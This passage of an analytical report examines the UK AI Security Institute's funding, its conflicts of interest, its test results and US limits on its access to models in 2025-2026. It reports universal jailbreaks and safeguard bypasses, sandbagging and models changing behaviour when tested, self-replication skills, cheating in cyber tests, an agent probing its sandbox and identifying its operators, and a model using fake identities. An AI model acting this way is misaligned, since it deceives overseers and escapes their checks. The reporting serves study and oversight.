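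These amounts are not directly comparable. The fund buys investments that may make a profit, while the hardware plan pays partly for equipment. The minister gave no period for the hardware plan, and some of the public programmes may overlap. The £31 billion is private money, and OpenAI's pause shows that companies may never spend some of it. Testing is also much cheaper than building, so the institute would need less money than a data centre.

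It was unclear whether the institute could keep up with the models. Clifford had assumed that AI's computing needs would grow fourfold every year, but DSIT planned to keep the testing team at its existing size, with a little over 100 technical staff. The institute has priority use of the larger research network, which would help but would not fund more scientists. The government did not set aside more money for testing until the autumn 2026 Budget, so for most of the period the growth programme supported the institute without expanding it.

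The sovereign AI fund also gave the state a new financial interest in the industry. Its early investments included Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine, which the minister cited as examples of the fund's work on models. If either company develops a frontier model, the institute will have to test a product in which the government has a financial interest.

### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Sunak founded the institute, Clifford wrote the growth plan, and both later took jobs at Anthropic. At the time, former ministers needed advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before accepting such work, and its September 2025 letter to Sunak is public. In ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), he described a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser on economic and geopolitical trends. He said he would not advise on specific British policies or contact the government,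 and would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

The committee found no sign that he had made any decision in office in the hope of getting the job. He had met Anthropic only at group events, including the Downing Street meeting of May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to the company. The committee was more worried about influence, and wrote that people could reasonably fear that Anthropic would gain unfair access to government, especially during a debate about AI regulation.

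The committee therefore attached conditions, including that Sunak could not use privileged information. For two years after leaving office he could not lobby the government for Anthropic, advise the company on government contracts or initiate contact with government on its behalf, and he had to keep to strategy, economics and geopolitics. Anthropic confirmed in writing that it would separate his role from its lobbying. Sunak left office in July 2024, so the time limits expired about ten months after the committee wrote to him. Parliament still had no frontier AI bill before it at that point, and the policy he had shaped was still open to influence.

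Lord Booth-Smith, who had worked for Sunak in Downing Street, also joined Anthropic to work in external affairs. In *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic*, ACOBA identified a risk that he had seen sensitive information, but thought that eleven months and a change of government had reduced it. The committee also noted that DSIT, rather than Downing Street, had been responsible for AI policy. This is formally correct but understates Downing Street's part in AI policy under Sunak, who announced the institute himself.

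Clifford's case was more serious, because he meant to hold a public post and work for Anthropic at the same time. According to the science minister (McDonald, 2026), officials learned on 31 July 2026 that he planned to join the company. In August they agreed safeguards that would let him remain chair of ARIA. He would withdraw from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use what he learned at the agency to help the company. The public learned on 2 September that he was to manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America.

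Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's plan "a clear conflict of interest", because ARIA invests public money in research that often involves AI. She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

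Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that senior members of Parliament had forced him out. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* gives both accounts and cites a report by the news site Sifted that ARIA was a paying customer of Anthropic and other AI suppliers. Anthropic told Sifted that Clifford was not involved in those dealings, which ARIA's executives handled with outside lawyers. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

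McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay on until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not form a partnership with Anthropic, Clifford had to stay out of any discussion of one, and the agency had to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald also asked officials to consider how to strengthen the department's process for handling conflicts of interest. He explained how they had assessed Clifford's conflict but did not say whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve, the question most relevant to future cases.

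Sovereign AI, a public investment fund, handled a similar problem more openly in the same summer. Its *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) describes how civil servants chose the fund's new managing partner from more than 60 candidates, without ministers taking part. Ashman withdraws from decisions that involve her personal or financial interests, under terms agreed with the department's most senior official. By publishing this, the fund told outsiders in advance that conflicts might arise.

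Recusal works best when a conflict concerns a particular decision, such as a grant or a contract. It does less to address general knowledge of how ministers think and what persuades them. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that people who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the state's ability to argue for caution later. That is a reasonable concern about Clifford, who had advised two governments on AI. But neither he nor the others directed the institute's tests, so their cases are better evidence about the ministers and advisers who set policy than about the institute's scientists.

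### Safety testing as an export

Some supporters of the institute think growth and oversight largely don't conflict, because Britain can make money from AI assurance, which means checking that systems are trustworthy. In June 2026 the government listed "AI trust, integrity and assurance" as one of five fields in which it thought Britain had a competitive advantage. When Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, was asked in March about start-ups working on AI safety, she began her answer with the Sovereign AI Unit and its £500 million for future "national AI champions", according to Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026).

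Cavanaugh and Camilleri make the case most fully. They say the groups and firms that have formed around the institute add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. In their plan, the institute would give these firms common tools through Inspect, its free software for testing models, which several other countries' institutes already use. It would also help define what the government should require when it buys testing for sensitive systems such as power grids, and Britain's accreditation service would certify the firms that met the standard. This would help domestic firms win private customers as well as public contracts.

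The official forecast they cite, of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, depends on the government taking "the right interventions". If the industry was worth about £1 billion in 2025, it would have to grow by roughly 80% a year to get there. The only intervention they give a figure for is an £11 million innovation fund. They also cite a projection that the world market will reach $276 billion in 2030, but describe it as the upper end of the range. These figures are better evidence of what ministers hope for than of what the industry is likely to sell.

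The figures also cover assurance as a whole. Most customers will pay for a check on the product they are buying, but not for a study of whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the victims would mostly be other people. Taxpayers fund that work at the institute. A larger assurance industry would not necessarily fund more of it, though it could help indirectly by training testers whom the institute might hire.

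An assurance industry would also create conflicts of interest. Firms that depend on AI developers for contracts have a reason to be lenient, as company auditors do. If the institute promoted British testing firms, it would have an interest in their success while setting the standards by which the government judged them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit deliberately, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. On a frozen budget, any time those staff spent building a market would have left them less time for frontier models.

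### Has the industry captured the institute?

The clearest sign that a testing body had been captured would be a result it withheld or softened to please a company or a minister. No known published document or testimony describes such a case at the institute.

In at least one case, criticism of a partner company's product still reached Parliament. Anthropic was the first company to sign a memorandum and was helping to build the GOV.UK assistant. In the Lords in June 2026, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their public launch. Some of these could have revealed instructions for making dangerous substances, and the peer said that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister did not dispute this, but did not accept the peer's demand for a legal power to delay launches, which the institute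 lacked.

Later in the same debate the minister said that the institute focused on its "great relationships with frontier developers" so that it could test their models. The government therefore has a reason not to strain those relationships with a law. Ministers' reluctance to legislate is stronger evidence of industry capture, if there has been any, than the institute's findings are.

The absence of known cases is only weak reassurance, however, because the institute keeps many of its results confidential and ministers will not say which companies have granted it access. A dispute over another tester's report shows how this secrecy could matter. In October 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with some passages blacked out. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked for the full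 version, and Anthropic declined because the missing material could help its competitors. In his reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted that commercial secrets might justify keeping the passages from the public but not from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy within a week. Byrne knew to ask because the published report showed that passages were missing, but a committee may not know that a result exists if the institute keeps all of it confidential.

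## 2025 to mid-2026: what the institute did under its new name

Peter Kyle had promised in Munich that the institute's work would not change with its name. The institute's blog offers a rough check on that promise. Staff published 63 posts between the renaming and late July 2026, compared with 25 in the year before. They wrote much more about loss of control and cyberattacks, and devoted no posts to bias.

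### Where the effort went

The table counts each post on the AI Security Institute's list once, under the main subject of its title and summary.

| Main subject | February 2024 to the renaming | Renaming to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, including alignment and oversight of AI agents | 2 | 15 |
| Cyberattack and defence | 1 | 8 |
| Influence on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 | 6 |
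| Crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse images | 0 | 3 |
| Results covering several dangers | 3 | 1 |
| Testing methods and software | 8 | 10 |
| Partnerships, appointments and general news | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 25 | 63 |

The share of posts about loss of control rose from 8% to 24%. These figures are rough, because one post may represent a year of research and another a short announcement. Some posts also fit two categories, such as one on models that cheated in cyber tests, which is counted under loss of control. Still, the shift is large enough to refute the idea that "security" meant dropping the more speculative danger.

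The list is a poor guide to work on biological and chemical weapons. No post between the renaming and July 2026 was mainly about either, although both remained priorities. The institute had said in its research agenda that it would not describe that work. The counts therefore measure what the institute chose to publish, which differs most from its actual work in the most sensitive fields.

The institute continued its research on society but narrowed the scope. In April 2025 it gave 20 outside projects up to £200,000 each to study how to protect financial markets, healthcare and transport from AI failures, as it announced in *Strengthening AI Resilience*. It also studied voters, emotional dependence on chatbots and productivity at work. By the end of the year it had limited its societal research to effects closely tied to what models can do, leaving out more diffuse economic and environmental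 ones. It did not follow up the earlier experiments on how models treat rich and poor teenagers.

After the renaming, the institute also stopped publishing reports that assessed a single model for several dangers, a loss that drew less notice. In late 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly published such reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute's later posts on named models covered either their hacking abilities or their tendency to act against their users' intentions. An outsider could learn how well a particular model attacked a network, but not how much it would help someone make a pathogen.

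### Two years of tests in one report

Until December 2025 the institute shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That month it published the first broad account of them, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered models released between 2022 and October 2025. For most tests, staff ran each task ten times on each model, then tracked the best score any model had reached by a given date.

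The institute tested models in biology and chemistry with two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models first beat the experts on the biology set in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored about 60% higher than those experts.

To test whether AI could help novices, the institute also asked people without scientific training to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable set as those with only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9). In its first months, the institute had found that a model often gave a malicious user about as much information as a web search, so the danger had grown considerably. A workable plan is still some way short of a successful experiment, but staff confirmed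 in a real laboratory that some AI-written instructions could be carried out.

The testers found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they examined. These attacks were becoming harder to devise. The time an expert needed to get dangerous biological information rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Progress was much weaker outside biology and for some companies' models. Safeguards did not improve automatically as models became more capable. In data from a public hacking competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that safeguards depended mainly on the effort and money a company put into them, which helps the case for legislation because a law can require companies to make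 that effort.

Ministers gave the report an economic purpose, though its findings contained little to reassure investors. In the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), they tied the report to "national renewal" and argued that reliable AI could support cleaner energy and more efficient public services.

### Mythos and the simulated network

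Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws around the world. According to The Star, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing. Six days after the announcement, the institute published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

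The testers began with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack combines many. To test a whole attack, the institute had built a "cyber range", a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on a second range, which imitated industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers there, so the test did not show how well it could attack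 the control systems themselves.

Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Mythos was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might have done better. But the simulated networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly protected companies once it had access to their networks, and that nobody could yet say how it would perform against good defences.

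On 13 May the institute updated these results, reporting that a newer version of Mythos had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the first range by then. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggeration and said that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on various cyber tests. The institute's results also show that Mythos was not unique for long. That weakens any claim that Anthropic had something its rivals lacked, but it increases the danger to everyone else, since two companies had models that could complete the first range.

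### How long defenders have

Anthropic could hold Mythos back because it is a closed model, which runs only on computers the company controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and its developer cannot recall it. Defenders therefore need to know how soon open models will match closed ones.

In July 2026 the institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reported tests of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Staff gave each model 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task, and then ran both models on the simulated networks. On the short tasks GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network "The Last Ones" it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.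 In unpublished tests of models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The institute regarded the comparison on simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks. It also warned that the result did not show whether open models would soon repeat the recent leap by Mythos and GPT-5.5. In the United States, CAISI (2026) reached a similar overall conclusion, judging GLM-5.2's general abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before.

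The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again.

Given these results, early access to American models mainly gives the British government several months' warning of abilities that will probably spread, rather than a chance to stop them spreading. A British law on the leading developers could lengthen the warning, but it would do little about a model that a Chinese company had already put online.

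### Political persuasion

Although Kyle had said the institute was not looking into freedom of speech, its staff ran some of their largest experiments on political opinion. *Science* published the first study in December 2025. In the earlier version, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person of a set position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

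The study tested two common fears, that ever larger models will become irresistibly persuasive and that models will tailor arguments to each person's weaknesses. Ten times as much computing power in training went with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points in persuasion, and tailoring added less than half a point. Developers could achieve more through additional training after a model was built, and through instructions. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive.

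The most effective training method used a second model as a judge. The main model produced at least 12 replies at each turn, and the judge picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger OpenAI model. A campaign or a hostile state would therefore not need the best models to be this persuasive.

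The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after conversations with one model, 36% to 42% of the original persuasive effect remained.

The second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had won did not close the gap. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The debaters took roughly 95 seconds to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters.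 In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

All these conversations took place in text, with people who had agreed to take part in a study, and a voter can end a chat at any time. The institute's other research gives some reassurance about ordinary chatbot use, which is less dangerous than deliberate persuasion. It estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for election research in the week before the 2024 general election, but its experiments found that chatbots and web searches improved people's political knowledge almost equally.

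### Testing for loss of control

The institute separately tested the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, and installing itself on new machines and staying there. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and buying computing power. The institute thought they were unlikely to complete the whole sequence outside a laboratory.

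Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, is a harder problem because it would undermine every other result. Models could do this when told to. The institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that they also did it unprompted, and found no case of a model reasoning about doing badly on purpose. In a few records, however, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. Staff tried to detect sandbagging by reading a model's output and by looking for signs of deception in its internal activity. Both methods became less accurate when a larger model faced a more complex task, and the institute accepted that models might be sandbagging in ways it could not detect.

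This research became more practical in 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's summaries, staff tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research and attacked the monitoring systems that companies use on their own AI agents. They also found cheating in all their cyber evaluations. In one exercise they placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sealed test environment. Despite their precautions, it identified the institute, inferred one operator's identity, and reconstructed some of their research.

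In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60 projects in February 2026, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, although the institute says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the applications in detail. Economists at Yale and MIT received grants to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check.

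Total funding came to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, as did the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* justified the work with a familiar argument, quoting Narayan's view that people must trust AI before the country can benefit from it. The growth argument brought money to the most speculative part of the institute's work, but it also meant that the companies whose models the institute tests were helping to pay for its grants. This conflict of interest is reduced because the money goes to outside researchers and not to the testers, though OpenAI's share was about a fifth of the total.

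In February the government promised a second round of the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* for the summer. By August the project's website carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason. The institute's budget had fallen slightly and then been frozen, which may have contributed.

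### From a test to a consequence

Developers are usually the first to act on the institute's results. In spring 2026 its red team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and report back: "They actually strengthen their system with us." *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director, reported that joint exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse had uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks.

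These accounts come from the institute, and companies seldom publish what they fixed or when. The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours does not depend on these accounts, and it suggests that some safeguards did improve. But the companies were also adding their own defences, so it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the institute's work. If the peer who told the Lords in June about Anthropic's models was right, some findings did not lead to a fix before launch.

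On 15 April, two days after the Mythos evaluation appeared, Kendall and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, responded with an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. The advice was sensible and close to what the institute had recommended, but it placed the whole burden on the possible victims. The ministers asked nothing of Anthropic or OpenAI, and had no legal means of requiring anything from them.

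Kendall and Jarvis also stated the finding more broadly than the institute had. The institute measured the length of hacking tasks that models could complete by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months. Two weeks later Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, applied the figure to AI in general and used it to predict what models would do for software engineers by the end of 2027. Kendall also said that the institute had "tested and verified" Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but it had verified only part of them, on networks that it had built without defenders.

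Much of the institute's other work never becomes public, including its exercises with the security services on how to respond to future AI abilities, and much of its work on biological and chemical weapons.

### Standing abroad

The Mythos tests gave ministers something to offer other countries. Kendall told reporters that many governments wanted to learn from the institute, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In her speech at RUSI on 28 April, she based a foreign policy on that interest. She argued that Britain could not build everything itself, so it should become "an indispensable partner" to others by backing British AI companies through the Sovereign AI fund and working with other middle powers on joint investment and AI security.

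Kendall therefore saw both the testing body and the investment fund as ways to give Britain leverage. She said that safety was not meant to stifle innovation, and called demands to pause AI "a double betrayal" of British talent and interests. She also said that working more closely with middle powers would not weaken relations with the United States.

ADS Advance's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026) reported that Narayan signed a memorandum of understanding between the British and Australian institutes in Canberra on 25 May. The institutes agreed to share findings on what models can do, carry out joint research, develop common testing practices and consider staff exchanges. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security on 30 June. In July the international network of institutes, which Britain chairs, met in Seoul to continue work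 on the best practice in testing that Kendall had promised to publish. That month, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

Australia had opened its own institute that year, after Jade Leung of the British institute visited Australian government leaders. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told the New York Times that the British body had become a template for others. Even the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to the British approach. The American centre was to receive about $10 million in 2026, far less than the British institute.

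The institute's most widely shared product may be its software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source set of tools for building and running tests on language models. Inspect handles the instructions a model receives, the tools the model may use, long conversations, and the grading of answers by another model. The institute later added dozens of ready-made tests, sealed environments in which AI agents can act without doing harm, and tools for studying how to control an agent that works against its operators. Beaumont reported that governments, companies and academics around the world used these tools.

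Shared software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's results. It also gives Britain influence that no laboratory can withdraw, unlike early access to a model, which the US government interrupted in September 2026.

### Doubts about the institute

Many people fear that the institute's work is insufficient, according to a New York Times report in The Star. The report said that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create their leading models, keep much of their work private and have no regulatory power. By the institute's own account, its testers use a version of the model through the developer's interface, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. Often they cannot train the model further to see what a determined attacker could make it do, so the institute warned that it might be underestimating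 how capable models are. Beaumont wrote in his review that developers keep working with the institute because its tests are rigorous and reflect real risks.

The institute says it keeps its most sensitive tests secret because publishing them would help people misuse AI. This is a good reason to withhold laboratory instructions or successful jailbreaks, but a poor one to withhold the names of the companies whose safeguards failed within minutes. The institute also left those names out of its Trends Report, explaining that it wanted to show general trends, not compare developers. A comparison would be useful to buyers and legislators, and embarrassing to the companies.

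The institute does not claim to need regulatory powers. In its research agenda, it described itself as an "independent technical partner to labs" that can also turn its findings into standards for developers and other governments to adopt. Leung told the New York Times that she worried most about how slowly governments respond compared with the pace of the technology. Anthropic decided to hold back Mythos before any government acted and before the institute published its results. In June, Anthropic also made the decision to release the successor, Claude Mythos 5.

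## June to October 2026: Washington restricts access to American models

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what a country's companies may supply to foreigners, and the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer, Americans included, to be sure of complying. The models came back on 1 July.

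### What the June order meant for Britain

British customers lost access to the models along with everyone else, and their government had no say. When the Lords discussed the order four days later, one peer complained that Anthropic had been given less than 90 minutes, and said the White House had gone from no regulation of AI to "100% control". Another saw no hidden agenda, saying the Americans had found security flaws and used the legislation they had. The minister said the government was in touch with Washington but would not discuss American export decisions, according to Parallel Parliament.

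*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation and advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, a later order could shut out British users while Americans keep access. The June order hurt American businesses too, which gave Washington a reason to end it quickly.

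The institute had already tested both models, because Anthropic had given it access before their launch. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for allied governments, so the institute's British staff presumably also lost access on 12 June. The minister did not tell the Lords whether they had.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had received no written details. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without any bypass. It added that the British institute, the American government and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that nobody had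 found a universal jailbreak. A peer in the same Lords debate claimed that the institute had found ways around the safeguards. The two claims are compatible, because Anthropic accepted that narrower methods existed.

American officials who learned of a weakness in Fable 5 could cut off access worldwide the same evening, while British testers who found one could report it to Anthropic and hope for a fix.

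### Washington decides who goes first

The American government had been moving towards this position since the spring. In May it signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In late June, while Anthropic's models were still off, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases but that the company would cooperate, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), though the White House called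 the arrangement voluntary.

This undermined the assumption, which ministers had held since 2023, that Britain's access was a matter between the institute and each laboratory. They had cultivated the laboratories throughout that time, but a company's goodwill is useful only if its own government lets the company act on it. After the June order, Anthropic had good reason to take a White House request seriously even when the law did not require it to comply.

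### The Mythos 5.1 affair

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), the model had relaxed safeguards and only approved partners could use it. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had let comparable American organisations test the model but had not given the British institute access. It was the first time the company had excluded the institute from testing before a release.

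In a brief published explanation, Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the American government to extend access to others at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office, which had taken over the institute, said only that the institute continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

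Anthropic may also have withheld Mythos 5.1 because the institute had embarrassed it in July by reporting that Mythos 5 used fake identities during a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) discussed the report and the withholding together, but noted that Anthropic had not linked them. Anthropic's reference to the American government, and what Washington did later in the month, make official pressure the likelier cause. But the institute could not prove this or demand an answer, and a company annoyed by a critical finding could have acted in the same way.

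Other developers were still giving the institute early access. In the first week of September it tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, which the company classed as having a "critical" level of cyber capability. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that British officials nevertheless feared Washington alone would come to review frontier models.

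A model that is unavailable in Britain could still pose a danger there. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, attackers could use a stolen model like Mythos 5.1 against British networks before any British tester had seen it. The institute can at least begin testing publicly released models on launch day, but it cannot examine a model sold only to selected Americans.

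### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the American president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, had met Donald Trump at the United Nations in New York on 22 September.

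*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed two reasons that a senior American official gave Politico. The government wanted to make American systems secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and it claimed priority "because they're American companies". It also said it had applied the same policy to every new frontier model. The institute's test of Astra three weeks earlier does not necessarily contradict this claim, since American agencies may have seen Astra first.

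Security was a reason for American officials to start testing early. A model that finds software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government will want to repair its own systems before others learn where to look. But this doesn't explain why British testers had to wait for the Americans to finish. The two teams could have worked at the same time, as they had on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The institute does not release models, and its staff already handle the findings of the security services.

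OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute did not have access to Anthropic's model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If so, the hold had already affected general-market products as well as one specialised tool.

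While the restriction lasted, Narayan argued that testing was not enough and that countries also had to build up their defences (Stan 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). He had good grounds for saying so at any time, but it was also the only course open to him, because his testers had just lost access to the newest models.

### How access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. It was 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

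*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the Telegraph credited Narayan's behind-the-scenes lobbying for the reversal. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States, and that he credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles for ministers and technology executives. Neither account is easy to check, and both flatter the British side. American policy was also changing for other reasons. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer stance towards international safety work, in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Those reports mention no British concession in return. Britain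 might have offered one on its digital services tax, but that dispute was still unresolved at the end of the month.

Companies could once again give the institute early access to their models without offending the administration, but they were not obliged to, and the White House could change its mind again. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

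According to the Telegraph, the restored access also covered Google DeepMind, which Politico had not named in September. If that is right, a laboratory headquartered in London had been waiting for American approval to show its models to the British government.

### Would a British model have helped?

In her April speech at RUSI, Kendall had called for a "decisive shift" towards British investment and sovereignty in AI. The order gave her argument an example. Lord Tarassenko, the Oxford engineer who had criticised the Bletchley agenda in 2023, warned in the Lords that Washington would restrict access again. He now advised the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, and proposed that it lead a team to train a British model on national data, such as the archives of the BBC and the Met Office. He thought this would cost "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars".

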